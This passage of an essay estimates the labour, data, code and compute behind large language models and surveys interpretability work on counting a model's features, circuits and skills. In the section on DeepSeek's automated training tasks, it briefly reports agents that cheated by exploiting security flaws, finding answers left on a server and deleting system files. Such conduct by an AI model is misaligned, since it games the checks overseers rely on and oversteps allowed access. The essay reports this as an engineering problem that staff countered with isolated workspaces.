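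The numbers are not comparable because each company decides whom to include. OpenAI's early papers name only authors in the academic sense. Its GPT-4 report also credits people who monitored the training run and people who worked on communications, pricing and legal questions. DeepSeek lists its data annotators and its business and compliance staff. Google's report covers a family of models. A list may include both people who spent two weeks on a project and people who spent two years on it.

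The lists rarely include the outside contractors who write and rate example answers, and they never include the developers of PyTorch, the designers of the chips or the researchers elsewhere whose published methods the company used. An estimate of how many people it takes to build a language model from nothing would have to count many of them, but an estimate of how many a company needs to hire today would not.

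Meta's list is the most useful for estimating labour because it includes only people who worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project's duration. The core contributors worked on it for at least two-thirds. If all 500 people had worked only a fifth of the time, they would have contributed 100 person-years for each year of the project. The core contributors must have raised this considerably, so a few hundred person-years is a reasonable guess for the whole project. For GPT-4, nearly 300 people working one or two years each would make 300 to 600 person-years.

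Vepstas's estimate of dozens of person-years was for two cycles of a different project, so these totals don't show that it was wrong. The totals are close to the 500 person-years that Pell wanted funded, although the money went to the kind of system he thought belonged at the edges, and well below the 2,000 that Cyc took. If each of the 3,000 people on Google's list had worked for a year, the total would equal Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years. But Turing expected his sixty programmers to write everything the machine knew, whereas the staff of these companies left that to training.

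A rich company racing its competitors will assign extra people to anything that might save a month, so it can employ more people than the project needs. The smallest team that succeeded is a better measure of how many are necessary. DeepSeek-V3 was competitive with GPT-4o on many tests, so about 200 people, including annotators and compliance staff, were enough to build a leading model at the end of 2024. They could rely on several years of published research by larger groups, as Karpathy could when he wrote a small chat model by himself.

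### When AI writes the code

Lines of code and person-years have both become worse measures since AI systems began to write software. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (added to the shared version of a program) in May 2026. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't measure how difficult the code was to write. But if Anthropic's engineers still wrote as many lines as before, Claude's 80 per cent would make the total five times as large, and someone who estimated the human labour from the number of lines would overestimate it by a factor of five.

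Carmack's argument from how much one person can type is also much weaker now. According to the blogger who compared OpenClaw and NanoClaw, an engineer with a coding agent can add 15,000 lines in a few minutes. At that rate, 20 million lines would no longer take centuries. If nobody has to read the code, one person might be able to produce even a very long program.

Generated code usually needs more work before people can rely on it, and the same blogger gives two examples. A compiler written by Claude can compile the Linux kernel, but it produces much slower code than the standard compiler, GCC. Some of its weaknesses are in the basic design, and he thinks making it fit for serious use would take about as much work as writing a compiler directly. Cloudflare used AI to build a copy of the web framework Next.js in a week, and within days of the announcement people found critical security flaws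 in it, including some already fixed in the original. He concludes that newly generated code is worth almost nothing until someone reviews it, but that reviewed code is worth as much as ever.

He makes his living from conventional software, and AI systems are also getting better at checking code. But his distinction suggests that future estimates would do better to count the code that people must understand and vouch for. Carmack's figure is easy to convert to this measure, since one person can know 30,000 lines well. OpenClaw's half a million lines are probably too many for anyone to know that well.

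### How far has Carmack's claim been tested?

Language models can confirm Carmack's estimate only if they are the kind of system he meant. In 2022 he said that a network into which "you push something in, something comes out" was not close to a being. He wanted a system that learns throughout its life, remembers what happens to it and can take on any task, and he imagined businesses hiring copies of it as remote workers. Current models do much more of this than those of 2022, but they still do most of their learning before release.

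If today's best models count as general, the evidence on Carmack's estimate is mixed. The basic method fits into far fewer lines of code than he allowed. The programs that companies use to train their models are probably much longer, but the leading American companies keep them private, so outsiders can't count the lines. The estimate remains untested for anyone who requires lifelong learning, because nobody has built such a system. Language models do show that a program can gain a great many abilities while its core hardly grows, as Carmack assumed.

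Carmack's own company, Keen Technologies, has not tried to test the estimate in public. It raised $20 million in August 2022. Its first public milestone after the funding was a partnership with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). When he presented Keen's research in 2025, Carmack had a team of six, according to Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*.

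That research involves a robot, which is surprising because in 2022 Carmack called working with physical objects in real time an enormous handicap and said he would almost write off anyone who made a robot body the cornerstone of their approach. In the talk described in Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that AI research had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the program acts. In 2022 he had already wanted methods that could run in real time at 30 frames per second.

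*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors include Carmack and Sutton, describes a program that learns to play Atari games on physical equipment. A camera films a small screen showing the game, and three motors move an ordinary joystick. Coded squares beside the picture show when the program has gained or lost points. The apparatus costs less than $1,000. A neural network starts with no knowledge of the game and learns for five and a half hours at 30 frames per second, or about 600,000 frames. The team tried six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, and repeated each at least four times. The program improved at all six over nearly 145 hours of play without human help.

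In a second experiment, Javed and colleagues moved what the program had learned to another robot of identical design. The program did worse on all six games. In Pong it moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball, because the new robot's timing was slightly different. On two games they let the program keep learning with the new robot, and its play improved again. This modestly supports Carmack's view that a general system has to keep learning after its training ends.

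The robot built by Javed and colleagues is not evidence about the size of an AGI, because each run learned only one game and the game supplied the points. They present it as a platform for experiments and make no larger claim for it. In 2022 Carmack criticised DeepMind's Gato, a single model that plays many Atari games, on similar grounds, saying that it still depended on a hand-coded reward for each game. His own forecast was for 2030. He thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that somebody would have an AGI showing clear signs of life by then.

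## Where did the knowledge that nobody programmed come from?

Almost all of a language model's knowledge comes from its training text. The programs that train language models contain no facts about glass, kings or tax law, and the teams that write those programs are far too small to have entered that knowledge by hand.

### How prediction stores knowledge

Suppose the text includes the sentence "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it shattered." A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives each token about the same probability, so "shattered" gets roughly one in 128,000. Developers measure the error as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so the error here is about 17 bits. If training raises p to a half, the error falls to one bit. The goal of training is to minimize the average error over all the text.

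Each adjustment changes many predictions, because they share the same parameters. An adjustment that makes "shattered" more likely also affects predictions about dropped plates and broken windows. Over billions of passages, changes that help in many places add up, while those that help with only one passage mostly cancel out. The network's predictions come to reflect the fact that glass is brittle, although no single parameter represents it. Lenat's team did similar work by hand when they moved each fact to the most general frame for which it held.

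Learning to predict text also gives a network knowledge that writers leave out. Hardly anyone writes that a person who has dropped a glass will probably want a broom, but stories are consistent with such facts, so a network has to learn them to predict the next sentence well. Lenat's staff had to think of each unstated fact and enter it by hand, which took an average of about eight minutes per assertion over the whole project, whereas the computing for an extra page of training text costs a small fraction of a cent. Prediction replaced hand entry for this reason. However, people can read one of Cyc's assertions and correct it without disturbing the rest, which nobody can reliably do with a fact in a network.

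The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and publishes their size and the amount of training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. It uses only 49 billion of the parameters for any one token, because the network consists largely of separate blocks and activates a few at a time. At two bytes per token, the training text would fill 66 terabytes. The parameters fill about one terabyte, so the network can store only a small part of the text word for word.

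The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens of text, nearly as much as Pro. Before any training on dialogues, Pro answered 55 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly and Flash 30 per cent. On school mathematics problems they scored 93 and 91 per cent. Extra parameters seem to help most with remembering facts, which fits Karpathy's guess that a core used only for thinking could be small. But Pro also does nearly four times as much computation per token, and the mathematics scores are too close to 100 per cent to leave much room for a difference.

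According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's next model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a separate memory, but uses at most 16 billion for any one token, not many more than V4-Flash's 13 billion. It scored 42 per cent on the same factual questions. That suggests the total number of parameters matters for storing facts, although this model was also trained on about 40 per cent more data.

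### Fifteen trillion tokens in person-years

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). In English, a token is about three-quarters of a word, so 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words in that year. Reading the whole text once would take about 375,000 person-years, nearly 190 times the labour that went into Cyc.

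No project could have entered this much text by hand, and no developer can have read more than a tiny sample of its model's training text. But the figure doesn't measure how much text a general AI system needs, since a person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day has encountered only about 220 million by the age of twenty, one fifty-thousandth of the total. It also doesn't measure knowledge, because much of the web is repetitive and developers often train on good text more than once.

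The training text took far longer to write than it would take to read. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed 30 words a minute, which is typing speed with almost no time for thought, and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At those rates, 11 trillion words would take about three million person-years and cost $24 billion. By their estimate, the text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

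Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low rates. Their method prices the Encyclopaedia Britannica at about $86,000, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. But replacement cost is only one way to value text that already exists. People wrote most of it for other readers, who still have it, and any number of developers can train on the same copy. Kandpal and Raffel have a good case that the writers contributed far more labour than the developers did, but that doesn't mean a new project has to supply that labour again.

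### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

The success of learning from text seems to fit a pattern that Sutton (2019) described in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have outperformed methods with human knowledge built in, "and by a large margin". Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that improves with more computation eventually overtakes one that improves only when somebody adds another rule.

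Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Most computer chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of positions, and they were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same course twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should build in only the methods that can discover them. In other words, he expected a general AI system to have little designed complexity and an enormous amount of learned complexity.

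The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that AI systems still depended on human work. The networks that recognised pictures in 2019 were convolutional, which means that they apply the same small detectors at every point of an image. People designed them this way so that they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. He also mentioned a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would have noticed that the sign was red. Engineers could fix this with far more labelled pictures, but people would have to collect and label them, and Brooks counted that as building in knowledge too. He called it "sleight of hand" to leave out such work, along with the design of architectures and special chips, and wanted to compare methods by everything they require.

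Later networks have weakened his point about architecture. The transformer now handles text, pictures and sound with much less tailoring to each. DeepSeek's engineers built the image-reading part of V4.1-Flash from a transformer and removed the convolution even from its first layer. They still design a great deal, including several ways to compress what the model keeps in memory during a long task, but these designs mostly save memory and computing time and contain hardly any knowledge about the world.

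Language models also don't fit Sutton's argument neatly, because they get their knowledge from people, though in bulk. He said so in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. His essay is about computation, but language models also needed human text to learn from. How far Brooks was right about the rest depends on how much work developers now put into data.

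### Experts for hire

Chat models learned from paid human judgement mainly through ratings. A contractor compared two answers to the same question and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices, and developers trained the chat model to produce answers that this network rated highly. As the models improved, judging their answers took more expertise. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that developers now pay lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade answers. These specialists also write tasks based on their own work, with marking schemes that a model can apply.

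The best figures are for one supplier, Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at rates of up to $100 an hour, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). The news site The Information later obtained a financial document, summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models). About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors.

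That makes roughly $410 million in pay. At the top rate of $100 an hour, it would buy about four million hours, or 2,000 person-years, and more at lower rates. So one supplier sold at least as much labour in six months as Cyc used in forty years. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake sell similar services, so the industry's total must be considerably higher.

These figures need some caution because 茄子 also gives year-on-year revenue growth of 70 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that half a year's revenue exceeded the whole of 2025's. The labour was also spread over several developers and many models, and some of it went into testing models rather than teaching them. The figures are still strong evidence for Brooks, since people are being paid on a large scale to put their knowledge into AI systems.

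The experts' work is still tiny compared with the text. If 2,000 people typed at Kandpal and Raffel's rate of 30 words a minute for a whole working year, they would produce about seven billion words, less than a thousandth of 11 trillion. They mostly supply what the web lacks, such as a lawyer's judgement of which of two plausible contracts would hold up in court.

### Tasks that models build for one another

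Much reinforcement learning now takes place in environments, which are simulated workplaces with a problem to solve, software to use and an automatic check on the result. People used to build most environments by hand, but DeepSeek has automated much of this. For programming tasks, the steps are roughly these:

1. One AI agent takes a public software project or a record of an employee's work with a coding agent, makes sure that the software runs, and designs a difficult change to it.
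2. Another agent sets up an isolated copy, writes the task and the tests, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task, and a separate one inspects their attempts for errors and loopholes.
4. If the inspector finds a fault, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through inspection again.

DeepSeek used no new training algorithm for V4.1-Flash after the initial training on text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes "essentially all" of the gains from this later training to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of synthetic tasks. This is the company's own assessment, but it had little reason to play down its algorithms. In the previous generation, DeepSeek had already replaced the usual network trained on human ratings by having the model itself grade answers that have no simple check, which required only a small set of human annotations.

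Both sides can cite this as support. Sutton wanted the search for good solutions to be "by our methods, not by us", and here the methods even produce the exercises. Brooks could point to the people who designed the pipeline, and to the employees and outside partners whose work sessions and complaints are its raw material. Engineers also had to stop the agents from cheating. During training, some agents exploited recently discovered security flaws or found answers left on a software server, and others deleted system files. DeepSeek's staff built a system that runs millions of isolated workspaces at once and restricts what each can access.

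Choosing the text takes human work too. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out web pages that programs had generated in batches and favoured scientific papers and technical reports. For V4.1-Flash it also removed writing by weaker models and poor machine translations, reasoning that they mostly repeat what is already there. Domain experts helped to define good quality, and staff tested data mixtures on a series of smaller models before the main run. They restarted the collection of pictures from a public web archive after noticing that their web crawler had favoured pages full of text over pages with useful pictures. Software applies these decisions to trillions of tokens, so the labour doesn't grow in proportion to the text.

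It is too early to say whether automation will replace the paid experts. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs Mercor, but investors had just given the company $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. V4.1-Flash still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

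### What the computation costs

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens. For each token, each of these parameters takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out the adjustment. The table applies this rule to five models, including Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*. It leaves out the later training on dialogues and tasks and some of the extra work that long texts require.

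| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 27 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion, including memory | Up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

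DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its earlier V3 model at $5.6 million, assuming it rented the processors at $2 an hour each. By the same rule, that run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the same price per operation, V4-Pro's run would cost about $16 million. Neither figure includes salaries, experiments or failed runs, which can easily cost more than the final run.

Only outside estimates exist for the leading American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, amounts of training text or costs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some fifty times V4-Pro's total, and cost roughly half a billion dollars. Kandpal and Raffel cite an estimate of tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4, with the cost of a leading model doubling every nine months. If that rate had continued from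 GPT-4's release in March 2023, costs would have risen about 25-fold by the autumn of 2026, to around a billion dollars. Nobody outside the companies can check this extrapolation.

Cyc cost about $100,000 per person-year. At that price, half a billion dollars would pay for 5,000 person-years, more than Turing expected the whole program to take. V4-Pro's $16 million would pay for 160 person-years.

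### Was the labour removed or moved?

Turing and Lenat expected people to spend thousands of person-years putting knowledge into a machine, unless it could soon learn for itself. Learning removed almost all of this work for knowledge that text contains. Developers no longer need to translate facts into a formal language, and a company of DeepSeek's size can build a model that answers questions on nearly any subject. Turing guessed that teaching a child machine would take much less work than programming an adult one. He was right in this respect, although the machine needed vastly more text than any child does.

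But total spending has not fallen. A leading model probably costs the equivalent of several thousand person-years, counting the developers' staff, the hired experts and the processors, which is the range Turing had in mind. Brooks was right that people would be busy elsewhere, but most of them are improving systems that already know far more than Cyc did. The cheaper models in the table suggest that much of the spending is optional, at least for developers who can build on richer companies' research.

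Nobody could have built these systems without the labour of writing the text they learned from. Developers today can treat that labour as free, as they do PyTorch, but the early estimators could not, because most of the text did not exist in a form that a computer could read. Even with the 200 lines of *microgpt*, Lenat could not have made a useful model in 1984, because he lacked both the text and the processors.

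## How many distinct parts does a trained model contain?

A language model stores what it learns from text in billions of unlabelled numbers. If a general AI system needs thousands to millions of narrow components, as komponisto thought, training may already have formed many of them in those numbers. Neither the size of the genome nor the length of the training program limits how many parts can form this way. Researchers can try to count the parts inside a trained network, but they first have to decide what counts as a part.

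### Why neurons are a poor unit

The obvious unit to count is the neuron, a small element of the network that multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results, and passes on a single number. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 of them. But many neurons are what researchers call polysemantic, meaning that they have no single recognisable function. One neuron might respond to legal citations, Korean text and web addresses.

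The usual explanation is superposition. A layer's activity at one token is a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2), or a point in a 768-dimensional space. If the network represents each concept by a direction in this space, at most 768 of those directions can all be at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be almost at right angles. Any one passage involves few of the concepts a model represents, so the network can use these extra directions with little risk of interference between concepts. Each concept then draws on many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts, so researchers try to count the directions, which they call features, rather than the neurons.

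In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. For 82 per cent of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. When they inspected 50 neurons and 50 features by hand, the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

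### Separating the features

To find the features, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. If x is the activity of a layer at one token, the rewritten version is

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes each feature's activity as

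fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ),

so a feature is either off or positive. Training adjusts b and every d, w and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the error in the rewritten activity. The second is a penalty on active features, and the researchers set its weight, λ. The list has far more directions than the space has dimensions, so without the penalty x could be rewritten in countless equally accurate ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f smaller and d longer, without changing the rewritten activity.

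To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages in which it is most active, or have a language model read them. They can then force the feature on and see what changes. One feature in Claude was active on computer functions that add two numbers. Templeton and colleagues raised it to five times its normal maximum and asked Claude what a function that multiplies would return for 1 and 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This is good evidence that the feature plays a role in the model's own computation and is not just a pattern in the autoencoder.

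### Dictionaries of any size

Researchers call the list of features a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million | 2 |
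| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million | 11 |

The researchers chose the size of each dictionary in advance, and all three sizes are powers of two, so finding twelve million live features in a single layer does not confirm that a capable system has millions of parts. Some features in a larger dictionary are finer versions of features in a smaller one, as with San Francisco. Others represent things the smaller dictionaries missed, such as a group of features about earthquakes.

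Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a dictionary with a million live features is likely, as a rough rule, to have a feature for a concept that appears at least once in a million tokens. To include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features. The total number of features therefore depends on how rare a concept the researcher wants to include.

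A model can represent a concept without having a single feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Whether New York City then counts as one part of the model or a combination of two depends on how "part" is defined.

The list also depends on chance, because an autoencoder's parameters start out random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among the features. Polysemantic features each cover several concepts, so they make a count too low, while redundant features make it too high.

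### Testing whether features are natural units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a model's units canonical if the list of them is complete, has no equally good alternative, and contains nothing that can be divided further. They looked for such units with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of the smallest GPT-2, and two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

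To test whether a dictionary leaves anything out, researchers added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction of the model's activity becomes more accurate, the new feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it becomes less accurate, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now includes it twice. In the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", pointed in a direction with no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. Adding features of this kind generally improved accuracy, and the same was true at each doubling up to 12,288 features. Most of the other features in the larger dictionaries repeated information already in the smaller ones.

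To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 entries, on the directions of the 49,152 features in a dictionary. It rewrote each feature as a combination of about four entries. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words beginning with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model descriptions of one feature's entries and asked which of five features they came from. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the entries accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so they do not fully describe the Einstein feature.

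The penalty on active features helps explain why larger dictionaries contain features for combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary incurs a smaller penalty, so the method can produce nine features even though the network represents only six things.

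Leask and colleagues studied two small models, using smaller dictionaries than Anthropic's, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results suggest that sparse autoencoders don't find such units, but another method might. The available counts for the smallest GPT-2 vary widely.

| Unit | Number in the smallest GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Layers | 12 |
| Attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens | 144 |
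| Neurons | 36,864 |
| Features in one layer | 768 to 98,304, as the researcher chooses |
| Parameters | 124 million |

### Counting skills instead

Another approach is to count what a model can do. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used pieces first. They wanted to explain why a language model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, while some abilities appear suddenly.

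The argument starts by ranking the quanta by how often the text calls for them. Suppose the frequency of the kth quantum follows a power law,

pₖ ∝ k^−(1+α),

where α is a positive number. Suppose also that a model has learned the n most common quanta, and that each missing one adds the same amount of error whenever the text calls for it. The avoidable error that remains is proportional to the total frequency of the missing quanta:

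pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … ∝ n^−α, approximately.

If each quantum takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the avoidable error falls as N^−α. The error therefore follows a power law in model size because the frequency with which quanta are used follows a power law. With α = 0.1, halving the avoidable error takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

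The same reasoning applies to training data. In D tokens of text, the kth quantum comes up about D × pₖ times. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples, then n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the error falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.1, halving the error takes about two thousand times as much text.

Each skill can appear suddenly in this model because the network either has a given quantum or doesn't. The average error still falls smoothly because it combines a huge number of these jumps.

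Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets designed to contain separate skills. For real language models, they first had to find the skills. They computed how training on each token would change the parameters, then grouped tokens with similar effects, assuming that such tokens draw on the same skill. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law, with an exponent corresponding to the one measured for the models' improvement. They describe this result as tentative.

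Later work supports parts of the theory. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how error falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. The paper also proposes an alternative, the Domino model, which can account for the speed-up from modern training methods that adapt the size of their adjustments. This model predicts the same exponent for parameters and steps, which seems closer to published measurements, though the paper does not claim that the model describes scaling fully. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a similar power law outside language, in how often each board position occurs when AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, plays Connect Four or Pentago.

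However, a power law of improvement is only weak evidence for discrete skills, because other theories predict one without assuming such skills. Researchers also have to choose how to group tokens, much as they have to choose the size of a dictionary.

Even if the theory is right, it does not set a total number of skills. With α = 0.1 and an unlimited supply of ever rarer skills, the thousand most common would cover about 53 per cent of all uses, the million most common 76 per cent, and the billion most common 88 per cent. The number of skills in a general system would depend on how many rare situations it must handle. The theory also contradicts komponisto's guess that a machine with 900 of its thousand components would be no better than a chess-playing squirrel, because most people would hardly notice the missing hundred if they were the least used.

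### How features combine

The quantization model treats skills as separate items but does not show how a model's parts work together. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers began to trace these interactions in detail, using methods that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed on an 18-layer model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained 30 million features across all the layers to stand in for the model's neurons, which let them calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones. A group of features connected in this way is called a circuit.

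One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The main circuit works as follows:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together make "Austin" the most likely next word.

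Lindsey and colleagues checked this by changing the original model's activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

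The California test suggests that the model has a mechanism for naming capitals that works across different states, instead of a separate circuit for each city. But the circuit also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a general method and a memorised shortcut at the same time.

The circuit has many features, which the researchers sorted into groups by hand, so the task takes more than three parts. Their method also takes as given how the model moves information between tokens. They say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

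### One part, many uses

Lindsey and colleagues found features in a model with much wider uses than narrow components, which would each serve one kind of task. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the answer while others work out its last digit. One of the last-digit features is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and leads to an answer ending in 5.

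The same feature was active in tables of astronomical observations, in a table of business costs and in academic references. In one case the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore seems to use one addition table for tasks that a person would list as separate abilities.

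Models also use some of the same machinery for different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for the idea of smallness, for opposites and for the language of the answer, and could change each of these separately. When they used synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French or Chinese, although the features had to be about four times as active as usual. A model with shared machinery can learn which words are opposites once, rather than separately for each language, and then needs only each language's own words and grammar.

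Languages share only some of the model's features. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only ten mattered enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. The first and last layers are also highly specific to each language. But Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, so as models improve, their abilities may grow faster than the number of separate mechanisms behind them.

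### A common workspace

The strongest evidence for shared machinery comes from a study of later Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). For each word in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated which direction in a layer's activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts so that each direction would reflect a general readiness to say the word, not its use in one context. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

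When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

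Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether many different operations use the same representation. They replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because its directions for them don't match those for the number words.

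The workspace is small, typically with about 25 word directions active at once. These never account for more than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity, yet later layers amplify them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each token across a wide band of layers, the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice exam questions. But its score on questions that required an intermediate step fell almost to zero, and it became worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at tasks such as translation, summarising and completing analogies.

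Much of the model's work does not depend on this workspace. When given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, the model named García Márquez. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, it named Victor Hugo. But when they made the same replacement and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model must also represent the language somewhere else, and someone counting its parts would have to decide whether the two representations count as one part or two.

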